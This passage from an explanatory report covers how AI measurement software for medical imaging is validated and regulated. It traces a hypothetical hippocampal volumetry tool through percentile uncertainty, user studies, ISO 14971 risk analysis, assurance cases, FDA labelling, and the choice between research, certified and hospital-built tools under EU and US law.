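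A patient's percentile is also less certain when the reference group is small. If the mean of 7.0 ml came from only 20 men, its 95% confidence interval would be about 6.6 to 7.4 ml, and the patient could be between the 4th and 22nd percentiles. With 200 men, the range would be the 8th to the 13th percentile. Even a database of 2,000 people can include very few men over 85.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the composition of any reference database in the labelling, including the number of people in each stratum or bin. For a database built in-house, it also recommends giving sex, race, age and disease conditions. For a well-known public one, it suggests a reference or a link. A hospital can use this description to check how many people of its own patients' age were in the comparison. The FDA doesn't ask in this guidance for a range around each percentile, which would be more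 useful to the doctor reading the report.

Measurement error also makes the percentile uncertain. If repeat scans differ by 1.6% on average, as THINQ's did for the left hippocampus, a second scan the same day could put the patient anywhere from about the 7th to the 15th percentile. A manufacturer that changes the segmentation network has to remeasure the reference population with the new version, because a shift of a few per cent in measured volume changes every patient's percentile.

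The more structures a report lists, the more likely it is to show a low result for a healthy person. Each healthy person has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile on any one structure. With 20 independent structures, 64% of healthy people would have at least one low result. Brain volumes are somewhat correlated, so the real share is smaller, but a doctor who scans a healthy person's report for red numbers will still often find one.

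### What studies of use have found

*Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton et al., 2021) tested percentile reports of this kind. Nine raters read MRI scans from 16 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with frontotemporal dementia and 15 healthy people, with and without a report comparing each person's regional brain volumes with those of 461 others. With the report, the raters as a group detected more of the volume loss. Accuracy improved significantly only among the three consultant radiologists, whose agreement with the diagnosis rose from 0.41 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

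This evidence modestly supports the hippocampal tool. The raters did not know the patients' symptoms, which a neurologist would know, and nobody in the sample had the kind of uncertain diagnosis that sends people to memory clinics. Three consultants are also too few to show that experience made the difference.

In the best-known randomised trial of automated measurement, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), either AI or a sonographer made the first estimate of ejection fraction for each of 3,495 heart ultrasound scans. Cardiologists then gave the final value without knowing which had made the first estimate. They changed that estimate by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the AI group and 27.2% of the sonographer group.

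The cardiologists didn't know whether the first estimate came from the AI, so deference to a computer can't explain the gap. They had still seen that estimate, so the researchers also compared the final values with an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same scan. The average difference was 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the other group. The trial took place at one centre and didn't measure whether patients did better.

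Later trials have focused on workload. A team at Juntendo University in Japan presented one of them, AI-ECHO, in November 2024. Four sonographers examined 585 patients, using automated measurement on randomly chosen days. Examinations took 13.0 minutes with the software and 14.3 without it. The number of measurements per patient rose from 25 to 85 with the software, so someone has to check 60 more for each patient.

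In PROMETHEUS, a trial from King's College London published in 2025, 58 sonographers scanned 78 pregnant women. Each woman had one scan by hand and one with AI that saved the standard views and measured the fetus. The AI-assisted scans were 42% shorter, and their measurements were more repeatable. The trial was too small to show whether the software changes how many abnormalities sonographers miss.

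A shorter scan benefits a hospital with a waiting list, and MDCG counts a positive effect on patient management as clinically relevant. But a shorter scan doesn't support a claim of better diagnosis. To show that, the maker of a hippocampal tool would need neurologists to diagnose memory clinic patients with and without the software's volume measurement. Both sets of diagnoses would then be compared with a final diagnosis, based on follow-up or other tests, by clinicians who hadn't seen the measurement.

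### Whether users catch wrong values

Regulators accept less testing of software when a user reviews its output, so the user's ability to spot errors is part of the safety case. Team-NB counts AI's effect on a user's thinking as an interaction between device and body, and the manufacturer has to address this effect when it asks for the exemption.

The evidence on whether radiologists catch software errors is not encouraging. In the Tokyo study, both radiologists accepted the software's misplaced line on the aorta. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the very experienced radiologists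 fell from 82% to 46%.

Those suggestions were categories. A misplaced measurement line on an aorta ought to be easier to see than a wrong category, but a wrong volume is much harder to see. If software overstates the volume of the hippocampus by 10% by enlarging it evenly in all directions, the outline is off by less than 0.2 mm on each side where the structure is 10 mm across, which is too little for a radiologist to notice.

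Cardiologists in the ejection fraction trial substantially corrected the AI in one scan out of six. This shows they were willing to overrule it, but the trial had no independent true value for checking whether each correction was an improvement. COCIR describes cancer treatment planning software that, once sold, records every manual correction. Such logs are easy to keep and worth having, but they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

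A manufacturer can measure how often users catch the software's mistakes by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 60 scans with deliberately wrong measurements into a larger set, and users who don't know which ones they are catch 48. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. If the software makes a gross error in 1% of patients, a hospital that runs 2,000 scans a year would have 20 such errors, and about four would reach the report, or about six if the catch rate is at the lower end of the interval. The test has to run at the pace of a normal working day, because people who know they are in a study check more carefully.

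## Assembling the risk, software and labelling file

A performance study only measures the software's errors on the test scans. Regulators use the rest of the submission to judge how the software handles scans it shouldn't receive, whether hospitals run the version that the manufacturer tested, and whether neurologists understand the number in the report. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a risk management file, software documentation, a description of the user interface, cybersecurity evidence and labelling, as well as the validation results. EU law requires a similar set of documents.

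### One hazard from cause to harm

Manufacturers generally manage these risks under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For the hippocampal tool, that means tracing how a wrong volume measurement could hurt someone.

Suppose a patient moves during the MRI scan. Movement blurs the edges of brain structures and tends to make software underestimate grey matter. The network still finds the hippocampus but reports a volume of 5.4 ml when the true volume is 6.0 ml. That 10% error moves the 75-year-old man in the percentile example from the 11th percentile to the 2nd. The software has not malfunctioned, and 5.4 ml is an ordinary volume for a man with dementia, so nobody has an obvious reason to doubt the result.

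The manufacturer also has to estimate how often this happens. In an invented example, 400 of every 10,000 scans are blurred, and in 100 of those the volume is at least 10% too low. If nothing stops the error and one in ten of these wrong volumes leads to harm, 10 patients in 10,000 are harmed.

| Step in ISO 14971 | Entry for the hippocampal tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A plausible but wrong volume |
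| Cause | The patient moves, and the software measures the blurred scan |
| Hazardous situation | A neurologist relies on the false low percentile |
| Harm | A needless lumbar puncture, or a wrong diagnosis of dementia |
| Severity | Serious but rarely permanent |
| Probability before controls | 10 in 10,000 patients |
| Controls | Motion check, refusal to report, display of the outline |
| Probability after controls | 1.5 in 10,000 patients |

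If the blurred scan is the patient's first and the next one is clear, a volume measured 10% too low can instead hide about two years of shrinkage from Alzheimer's disease.

ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria in advance, as it does with the error limit. EU law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so they can't stop as soon as they meet their own criteria.

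### Controls and what they cost

Under the standard, the manufacturer should first try to design the risk out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. It could design out some of the risk by accepting only scan types that correct for movement, or by training the network on blurred scans.

The main protective measure is a check that estimates blur and withholds the volume if the scan is too blurred. Suppose it stops 80 of the 100 wrong volumes. The radiologist then sees the remaining 20 with the outline drawn on the scan. An outline that is slightly too small all round is hard to spot, so suppose the radiologist catches only five. That leaves 15 wrong volumes in 10,000 reports and, if one in ten of them leads to harm, 1.5 patients harmed.

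Combining the separate catch rates of the automatic check and the radiologists as if they were independent would overstate the share of errors they catch together. The errors that pass the automatic check are mostly subtle ones, which radiologists are also likely to miss. The manufacturer should therefore measure the radiologists' catch rate on scans that have already passed the check.

A limit on the output wouldn't help here, because software that refuses to report volumes below 2 ml or above 12 ml would still report 5.4 ml. Comparing the result with the patient's earlier scan is more promising. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that ignores a pedestrian's disappearance for a few frames, because people don't vanish. A hippocampus doesn't grow by 10% in a year either, so an increase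 of that size suggests that one of the two scans is bad.

To test the motion check, the manufacturer can scan volunteers once lying still and once moving, and use the still scan as the reference. If the check stops 40 of 50 wrong volumes, its catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The number of wrong volumes reaching a report could then be between 8 and 25 in 10,000. Simulated blur is cheaper but may not reproduce all the effects of real movement on an MRI scan.

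ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to look for risks that the controls create. Suppose the check rejects half of the 300 blurred scans that the software would have measured well enough, and 1% of the 9,600 clear ones. Those 246 scans, out of 326 rejected in all, would have given a usable volume. People with tremor, pain or confusion find it hardest to lie still, so the patients who lose their measurement are often those who most need one. The FDA's advice to examine the cases that a quality check discards applies to this check too.

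### The software, usability and quality standards

IEC 62304 covers how a company develops and maintains medical software. The company has to plan the work, write down requirements, test against them, control versions, deal with reported faults and keep track of software libraries that it didn't write.

Under IEC 62304, the amount of documentation depends on the harm the software could contribute to. Class A is for software that can't contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B for possible non-serious injury and class C for possible death or serious injury. Controls outside the software, such as a radiologist's review, can justify a lower class, but a motion check inside the same program can't. The standard doesn't cover final validation of the device, so complying with it doesn't show that the software measures accurately.

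Under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, the manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, identifies which mistakes with the interface could cause harm, and tests the design with representative users. For example, a radiologist may never see a "low image quality" warning in small grey type in a corner. The FDA's draft says that when a manufacturer relies on the interface to control a risk, its evaluation should show that users can find and apply the information.

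ISO 13485 sets requirements for a company's quality system, including staff competence, design records, suppliers, complaints and corrective action. On 2 February 2026, a new FDA rule replaced most of the agency's own quality regulation with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, adopted by reference with some US additions. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar, so the main effect is that companies selling in the US and abroad no longer need to maintain parallel systems. Companies with an ISO 13485 certificate are still subject to FDA inspection.

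The FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality rules when it reviews a 510(k), although companies can submit records from their quality system as evidence, so a hospital can't infer from a clearance that anyone has inspected the supplier. The FDA plans guidance on quality-system information in certain premarket submissions.

### Tying the evidence together

The file can run to thousands of pages, and a reviewer may struggle to see which document supports which claim. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links the claims to the documents. It starts from one claim about the device and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Safety engineers developed the method after industrial accidents, beginning with the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site in England. Neither the FDA nor EU law requires an assurance case for measurement software.

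Smith and Lin (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software*, built an assurance case for a program that outlines the aorta on chest CT. Their top claim is that the program gives correct outputs when people use it as intended. Four claims support it: the requirements are sound, the code meets them, the developers have written down every assumption about the inputs, and the inputs satisfy those assumptions. The evidence includes an artificial scan of a pipe with known dimensions, comparison with an older program that used a different algorithm, and reviews by an expert in medical imaging. One code review led the developers to replace an algorithm that relied too much on trial and error.

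Their case is a good model for structuring the file but not for the content a medical device needs, and they deliberately left out hazard analysis. After every change to the code, the program must reach a Dice coefficient of at least 0.95 against the comparison outline, but an outline of a 55 mm aorta that is 2.7 mm too narrow along its whole length would pass. The program also leaves users to check that they have loaded a suitable CT scan, and shows them a warning that they must click to dismiss. ISO 14971 ranks warnings as the weakest kind of risk control.

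AMLAS, from the University of York, starts from the hazards. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each adds part of the safety argument. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies it to a tool that suggests treatment for sepsis. AMLAS requires separate claims about *performance*, measured on a test set, and *robustness*, meaning that the software still works when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly with classification in mind, so a manufacturer of measurement software has to replace rates of right and wrong answers with errors in millimetres or millilitres.

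A short case for the hippocampal tool might look like this:

- Top claim: in adults aged 55 to 90, on the listed scanners, at least 95% of reported volumes are within 10% of the experts' value.
  - The limit is tight enough for the intended use.
    - Evidence: a calculation of how a 10% error changes the percentile.
    - Fails if neurologists use the volume to follow yearly change.
  - The software met the limit.
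    - Evidence: a test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training scans, with results by age and scanner.
    - Fails if clinics use the tool on different patients.
  - The experts' values are sound.
    - Evidence: the measuring protocol and the spread between readers.
    - Fails if every reader draws the border in the same wrong place.
  - Unsuitable scans produce no volume.
    - Evidence: the test of the motion check.
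    - Fails if a scan has a fault that the check can't recognise.
  - Hospitals run the version that the manufacturer tested.
    - Evidence: release records and a repeat test on the installed system.
    - Fails if someone changes the software or its settings.

The first supporting claim is already doubtful, because an error of 10% in either direction puts the 75-year-old man anywhere from the 2nd to the 31st percentile. That range is too wide for a report that flags people below the 5th. The manufacturer would have to tighten the limit or print the range beside the percentile. The study could have met the 10% limit without anyone noticing this problem. *Artificial intelligence in health care* recommends safety cases partly because writing one exposes unstated assumptions and judgements about risk.

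The claim about the experts' values also needs evidence. In a study cited by Hawkins and colleagues, an unchanged model's error rate fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

Assumptions about use also affect the numbers. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that leaving out-of-scope use out of the calculation overstates safety. Suppose the software makes gross errors in 1% of suitable scans and 10% of unsuitable ones. If 5% of the scans it measures in hospitals are unsuitable, the overall rate is 1.45%, which is 45% higher than a test on suitable scans alone would suggest. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) makes each assumption that needs justifying a separate claim, so it is harder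 to bury one in a footnote. A manufacturer can still omit an awkward assumption, so a reviewer should look for missing ones.

### What European assessors ask

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a questionnaire from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and IG-NB, its German counterpart. Manufacturers don't have to use it, but it shows what an assessor is likely to ask. The 2024 version doesn't yet cover the AI Act's specific duties. The table pairs some of its questions with answers the maker of the hippocampal tool could give.

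| What assessors ask about | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Methods other than AI | Comparison with radiologists who grade shrinkage by eye |
| Inputs that don't meet the specification | The motion hazard, with its estimated probability |
| What the screen shows when an input is invalid | "No volume reported: patient movement", with advice to rescan |
| The cases the software predicted worst | A review of the largest errors, with their causes |
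| Whether users blindly trust the product | A test with wrong volumes planted among the scans |
| The effect of the system being unavailable | Radiologists grade the scan by eye |
| Rewriting the model in another programming language | A plan of which tests to repeat |

Developers often train a network in one software framework and convert it to a faster one for the product they sell, and small numerical differences between the two can move a boundary the software draws. The notified bodies also ask whether the manufacturer can reproduce its own test results, which is difficult if it hasn't kept the exact data, code and settings.

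Team-NB and IG-NB currently hold that software which keeps learning after installation cannot be certified unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep it within validated limits. The hippocampal tool's network would have to stay fixed between releases.

### What users must be told

The FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging expects the labelling to contain enough for a user to obtain, understand and interpret each value. For the hippocampal tool, it might include the following, with invented figures:

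- Measurand: total volume of both hippocampi, in millilitres.
- Inputs: T1-weighted MRI at 1.5 or 3 tesla on the listed scanner models, with slices no thicker than 1.2 mm.
- Error: 95% of readings are within 0.3 ml of the experts' value for volumes of 3 to 5 ml, and within 0.5 ml for volumes of 5 to 9 ml.
- Known failures: movement can lower the volume by 10% or more, and about 15 such errors in 10,000 scans pass all the checks.
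- Quality checks: inspect the scan for blur and the outline for gaps. If either fails, rescan or don't use the volume.
- Users: radiologists trained to review the outlines.

A percentile report also needs a description of the reference population. If a manufacturer can't quantify the uncertainty, the FDA wants it to identify the main sources of variation, such as voxel size and image noise. The FDA also wants instructions for quality checks to explain how to do them, including where to get any phantom required. If the instructions only say "Ensure adequate image quality", each hospital has to invent its own test.

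The FDA's 2025 draft adds instructions for connecting the software to the hospital's systems. For example, it describes a data field labelled "sex", which may hold sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in another. The hippocampal tool uses that field to choose the comparison group, so a mismatch could change the percentile even if the measured volume was right.

EU law also requires the instructions to disclose the remaining risks. A company may be reluctant to publish a figure like 15 in 10,000, but the figure gives a neurologist a reason to look at the scan before ordering a lumbar puncture.

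### The FDA's example model card

A *model card* is a short standard summary of an AI model. The FDA's draft suggests a format and gives a completed example, but requires neither. The format begins with the device's name, version and type of model, then covers the intended users and patients, performance and limitations, risks and updates, and the data behind the model. The FDA based the order and layout on research with users and recommends sections that readers can expand on screen.

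The completed example card describes fictional software that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A test on 25,000 patients in five US health systems found a sensitivity of 84%. The card states that only 10% of participants were under 40, so performance in that group may be uncertain. It also describes a one-month trial at each new site and an automatic performance check every six months.

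The sample summary around the card has weaknesses that manufacturers shouldn't copy. Its comparison table gives the new software a sensitivity of 87%, against 82% for the predicate. But the 87% comes from data used during development, and the independent test gave 84%, so the lead is two points, not five. The summary also uses the names Hospital A and Hospital B for both training data sources and test sites, so a reader can't tell whether they are the same hospitals. The FDA advises that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.

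The card gives overall results, and the rest of the summary breaks them down by age, hospital and recording device. A measurement tool's errors vary too much with size and scanner for overall results to be enough on the card. The maker of the hippocampal tool should replace sensitivity with the error in millilitres for each range of volumes. The card should also show results by age and scanner model, and the share of scans the software rejected.

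## Choosing between research software, hospital-built tools and certified products

A neurology department that wants hippocampal volumes can buy a certified product (one with FDA clearance or a CE mark), download a free program that brain researchers have used for more than twenty years, or ask its own engineers to train a network. The free program may be as accurate as the certified one. A department that buys the certified product is mostly paying for a company that has stated what the software is for, tested it for that use and accepted legal responsibility for it.

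### What the makers of research tools promise

FreeSurfer, from Massachusetts General Hospital, outlines brain structures on MRI and reports their volumes and the thickness of the cortex. nnU-Net, from the German Cancer Research Center, configures and trains a segmentation network on a researcher's labelled scans. TotalSegmentator, from University Hospital Basel, is a set of networks already trained with nnU-Net. It outlines more than 100 structures on CT, including the aorta and each vertebra, and newer versions also handle MRI.

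Users of FreeSurfer accept a licence under which "clinical applications are neither recommended nor advised". TotalSegmentator's developers write in its documentation that it is not a medical device and is not intended for clinical use. The Heidelberg team released nnU-Net under Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence that doesn't mention medicine and supplies the code "as is", without warranties. None of these terms forbids clinical use, but a hospital that uses the software clinically does so at its own risk.

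| | Research tool | Certified product |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | None in patient care | Named patients, scans and users |
| Version | Whatever the user installed | A release that the maker tested |
| Changes | Developers may change the results in any release | The maker has to assess each change, and some need a new review |
| Tested limits | Scores in papers, on the researchers' own choice of scans | Limits set for the intended use, though the public may not see them |
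| Complaints | A forum, where nobody has to answer | A legal duty to record them and to report serious incidents |
| Responsible maker | None | A company that regulators can inspect |

The table has no row for accuracy because neither FDA clearance nor EU certification requires a device to be more accurate than free software. The FDA compares a new device with its predicate, and a notified body checks it against the EU's requirements. THINQ had clearance when its amygdala volumes differed from experts' measurements by about 70%.

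### Whether certified products measure better

Ochs, Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Automated Brain Volume Measures Obtained with NeuroQuant and FreeSurfer*, ran both programs on the same MRI scans from 60 people, of whom 20 were healthy, 20 had Alzheimer's disease and 20 had a mild brain injury. The correlation between the two programs' volume measurements ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 for 21 regions. It was only 0.31 for the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, and for the white matter of the cerebellum.

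NeuroQuant's whole-brain volumes were on average 6.5% larger than FreeSurfer's. A patient who moved from a hospital using NeuroQuant to one using FreeSurfer would seem to have lost about 6% of their brain volume. Healthy older people lose very roughly 0.5% a year, so the change of software would look like about 12 years of ageing. The study had no expert outlines to compare with, so it can't show which program was more accurate.

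*Automated MRI Volumetry as a Diagnostic Tool for Alzheimer's Disease* (Struyfs, Sima and colleagues, 2020) used expert outlines to compare FreeSurfer with icobrain dm, a commercial product from the Belgian company icometrix. For the hippocampus, the middle half of icobrain's Dice scores, which measure overlap with the expert outlines, lay between 0.86 and 0.88, and FreeSurfer's between 0.80 and 0.83. Icobrain's repeat measurements were also more consistent for every region except the parietal cortex. Several of the researchers worked for icometrix, and a developer who knows how its own experts draw borders has an advantage on a test that uses similar ones. Still, this is reasonable evidence that one certified product measured the hippocampus better than the standard research tool of its day.

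Both comparisons are old and involve versions that the makers have since replaced. NeuroQuant switched to neural networks in its 2024 version, and FreeSurfer has added them too.

Published scores are a poor way to compare open segmentation networks with commercial ones. In *TotalSegmentator* (2023), Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues report an average Dice coefficient of 0.943 over 104 structures, while Cortechs reported 0.70 for the NeuroQuant network that outlines white-matter lesions. Dice scores tend to be higher for large structures, so a good liver network will outscore a good lesion network. Ranking the networks would require testing them on the same scans of the same structure, and the test should compare measurements in millimetres or millilitres rather than Dice scores.

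Certified products also differ in performance. In 2024, van Leeuwen's group tested seven commercial programs that detect lung nodules on chest X-rays. Four did better than the average human reader, and the group found no evidence that the other three differed from the average reader. The study tested detection rather than measurement, but buyers of measurement software have no reason to assume that all CE-marked products perform alike.

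### What a fixed version is worth

The best argument for certified software is that somebody controls its changes, since a new version or a different computer can alter the measurements. *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version on Anatomical Volume and Cortical Thickness Measurements* (Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues, 2012) compared three versions of FreeSurfer on scans from 30 people. Volumes from version 5.0.0 differed from those of the two earlier versions by 8.8% on average, and by 64% for the worst structure. Switching between a Macintosh and a Hewlett-Packard computer, or between two versions of the Mac operating system, produced differences about half as large.

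An 8.8% change equals about two years of hippocampal shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease. A software upgrade between a patient's yearly scans could hide that shrinkage or appear to double it. The researchers advised against changing the version, operating system or type of computer during a study without reprocessing all the scans.

In *Reproducibility of Neuroimaging Analyses across Operating Systems* (2015), Glatard, Lewis and colleagues traced some of these differences to mathematical functions that the operating system supplies, which round numbers slightly differently from one release to the next. These rounding differences had almost no effect on short calculations but accumulated in long ones. When they used the research package FSL to outline deep brain structures on different Linux releases, most of the Dice scores comparing the outlines were above 0.9, but one was as low as 0.59.

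These studies are more than ten years old, and developers now often package a program with its libraries so that it uses the same mathematical functions on every computer. A hospital can do this with FreeSurfer and refuse every upgrade, but then someone has to remember why the old version must stay, and the hospital misses fixes for known faults. Companies change their software as well. The maker of a certified product has to assess how each change affects the results, but this doesn't guarantee that the results will stay the same.

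### Hospital-built tools in the European Union

EU law lets a hospital make and use its own devices without a CE mark. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation sets these conditions:

- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
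- It documents the design, the intended purpose and the performance data in enough detail for the authorities to judge the device.
- It publishes a declaration that names the device and states that it meets the safety and performance requirements in Annex I, or explains which ones it doesn't fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.
- It answers the national authority's questions about the device.

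Section 15 of Annex I sets accuracy requirements, so the hospital still has to show that its measurements are accurate enough. It does not need a notified body or most of the paperwork designed for companies.

The condition about equivalent devices is the hardest to meet for a common measurement such as aortic diameter, because many certified products already make it. The hospital has to show that these products serve some of its patients badly, such as those with grafts, or that its own tool is better. Saving money is not a valid justification.

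Suppose the hospital runs its tool and a certified product on the same 100 patients, and the average errors are 1.1 and 1.4 mm respectively. The per-patient differences in error have a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, so the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√100, or 0.15 mm. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.3 mm advantage therefore runs from 0.0 to 0.6 mm, which is barely evidence of any advantage. The same results in 400 patients would narrow the interval to about 0.15 to 0.45 mm, but the hospital would still have to argue that an advantage of that size matters to its patients.

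The Regulation doesn't state what happens when a hospital downloads a research tool instead of writing its own. A hospital that installs TotalSegmentator and uses its diameter measurements to choose patients for surgery has given the program a medical purpose that its developers disclaimed. Regulators would probably treat the hospital as the maker and expect it to meet the conditions above. Having a radiologist check every value doesn't remove that duty, and the Tokyo study showed that the radiologist may catch few errors.

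Because no notified body is involved, hospital-built tools also avoid the AI Act's main burden. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), also endorsed by the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, lists which kinds of device meet the conditions for high-risk AI in Article 6(1) of the Act, and in-house devices do not. The same aortic network would be high-risk if a company sold it, even as a class I device with a measuring function. The guidance isn't legally binding, and its list covers only that route into the high-risk category. Another route is the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, but an ordinary measuring tool wouldn't be on it.

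The other lawful route is a clinical study. An ethics committee reviews the protocol, patients consent, and the researchers can then test whether the measurement helps. Permission to use the software expires when the study ends.

### Hospital-built tools in the United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 5(5). Hospitals rely instead on the limits of the 510(k) duty, which applies to firms that must register with the FDA and that put a device into commercial distribution. FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice, and the agency's policy on medical software repeats this exemption for programs that a doctor writes and doesn't promote to others.

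BioWorld's *US Senate evaluates site-specific use of AI in health care* reports that many American facilities use algorithms tailored to their own patients, which avoids FDA regulation because nobody distributes the algorithms commercially. The software still meets the legal definition of a device, which depends on its intended use, not on whether anyone sells it. It is unclear whether the exemption for a doctor's own practice covers a health system with 20 hospitals and thousands of doctors.

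Lawyers therefore argue by analogy. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) compares hospital software with other things that providers make, including laboratory tests and single-use instruments that hospitals clean and reuse. In 2000 the FDA decided to treat hospitals that reprocess single-use devices as manufacturers. In 2024 it issued a rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, reasoning that such tests are professional services and not devices. A hospital could make the same argument about a radiologist's use of in-house AI software, but no court has had to decide whether software is more like a service than a device.

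Doctors also often defend using a research tool as off-label use, but that defence doesn't fit well. The FDA can't interfere when a doctor uses a legally marketed device for an unapproved purpose, but a research tool was never legally marketed as a device. American hospitals can also use an uncertified tool within a study. If the device doesn't pose a significant risk, the hospital's ethics board can approve the study without an application to the FDA. It is easier to argue that the risk isn't significant when the tool measures disc height than when it measures a diameter that could lead to surgery.

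Few hospitals said they relied on tools they had built themselves when researchers last asked. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey covering 2022. Among hospitals that used AI in medical imaging, 54% used only FDA-cleared products, 3% used only their own tools and 8% used both. The other 35% didn't specify the regulatory status of their software, and some may have used uncleared software without knowing it. The survey predates most of today's tools, and writing a segmentation program now takes far less skill than it did in 2022.

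### Gottlieb's proposal for academic hospitals

In October 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The framework would be a middle course between regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

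The proposal follows an earlier complaint by Gottlieb (2025), who objected in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* to how the agency treats AI built into software such as electronic medical records. Gottlieb argued that the FDA's approach could conflict with what Congress intended when it wrote the law on digital health tools, as Craven (2025) reported in *Gottlieb*.

There is a good case for a separate framework for hospital-built software. A 510(k) suits a product that a company sells to hundreds of hospitals with different scanners and patients. A network built for one hospital needs to work only there, and that hospital has the scans to test it. Engineers can also retrain it when the hospital buys a new scanner, while a company can't retrain its product for each of hundreds of customers. The present arrangement is the worst option for patients, because a hospital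 can use an in-house network in patient care without telling anyone outside how well it measures. Even a short public declaration like the one Article 5(5) requires would be an improvement.

The strongest objection to exempting hospital-built software from FDA regulation is that an error, such as a 14 mm mistake in measuring an aorta, does the same harm whoever wrote the software. A company selling an identical network would still be regulated, which competitors would reasonably call unfair. The law would also need to define when a local model has become a product, because academic centres own community hospitals, share code with one another and found companies.

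Hospitals' record of checking their own software partly supports both sides. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research in which 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy locally, and only 44% had used their own data to look for bias. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many lack the staff for such work. A framework restricted to academic centres would cover the hospitals best able to test what they build. But if many hospitals don't test the AI they already use, a law that relied on them to do so would need to include a way of checking that they had.

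I think the choice depends less on who builds the model than on whether outsiders can see the evidence. The details of Gottlieb's plan are still unsettled, and it is unclear whether Congress would pass it.

### Turning an open network into a product

A hospital that wants to share its tool, or a company that wants to sell one, can start from open code. CorticoMetrics, founded by FreeSurfer developers, drew on its research background to develop THINQ, a cleared product. The steps below follow a company that wants to build an aortic tool on TotalSegmentator, which outlines the aorta among other structures.

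A frozen version of the software has to include the weights, the settings, the steps that resize the scan and the underlying libraries, because the name and version number don't identify it well enough. In its fast mode, TotalSegmentator runs a coarser network on voxels of 3 mm instead of 1.5 mm, so two users of the same release can get different diameters from one scan. By default, nnU-Net trains five networks on different parts of the data and averages their outputs, so a company that ships only one of them to save time is selling something that the published paper didn't test. After freezing the version, the company can run 100 scans through the research build and the product build, and investigate any diameter that differs by more than, say, 0.1 mm.

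The code, trained weights and training scans can each have different licence terms. TotalSegmentator's main network is free for commercial use, but some additional networks, such as the one for high-resolution heart chambers, require a licence for commercial use. Some public scan collections forbid commercial use, and lawyers disagree about whether this restriction also applies to a network trained on them. If a company can't find out where the training scans came from and what the patients or hospitals agreed to, training a new network may be cheaper than defending its right to use the old one.

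IEC 62304, the medical device software standard, uses the term *software of unknown provenance* for general software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. A company that builds such software into its product has to name each item and its exact version, state what the product needs from it, specify the hardware and software it needs to run, and check the published lists of faults for any that could cause harm.

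A list of known bugs is enough for a library that opens image files, but not for the network that draws the aorta, because it doesn't describe what the network learned from its scans. In the EU, the AI Act will also require, according to MDCG, that the data for training, validation and testing be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company would have to meet this requirement for 1,204 scans that the Basel team chose. It also has to use the Act's terms carefully, because the Act calls the data for tuning a network "validation data" and the data for an independent evaluation "testing data".

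Training a new network with nnU-Net solves much of this. The framework is then the software of unknown provenance, and the company knows which scans the network was trained on and who outlined them. The company has to pay for the outlines, usually the project's largest cost.

TotalSegmentator outlines the aorta, but the company has to write the code that turns the outline into a diameter. That code needs a centreline, planes perpendicular to it, and a rule for whether the diameter includes the aortic wall. The company can verify this code on a digital cylinder of known diameter. The software also needs a check that rejects unsuitable scans and a screen that shows the measurement line. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, which research scripts seldom do.

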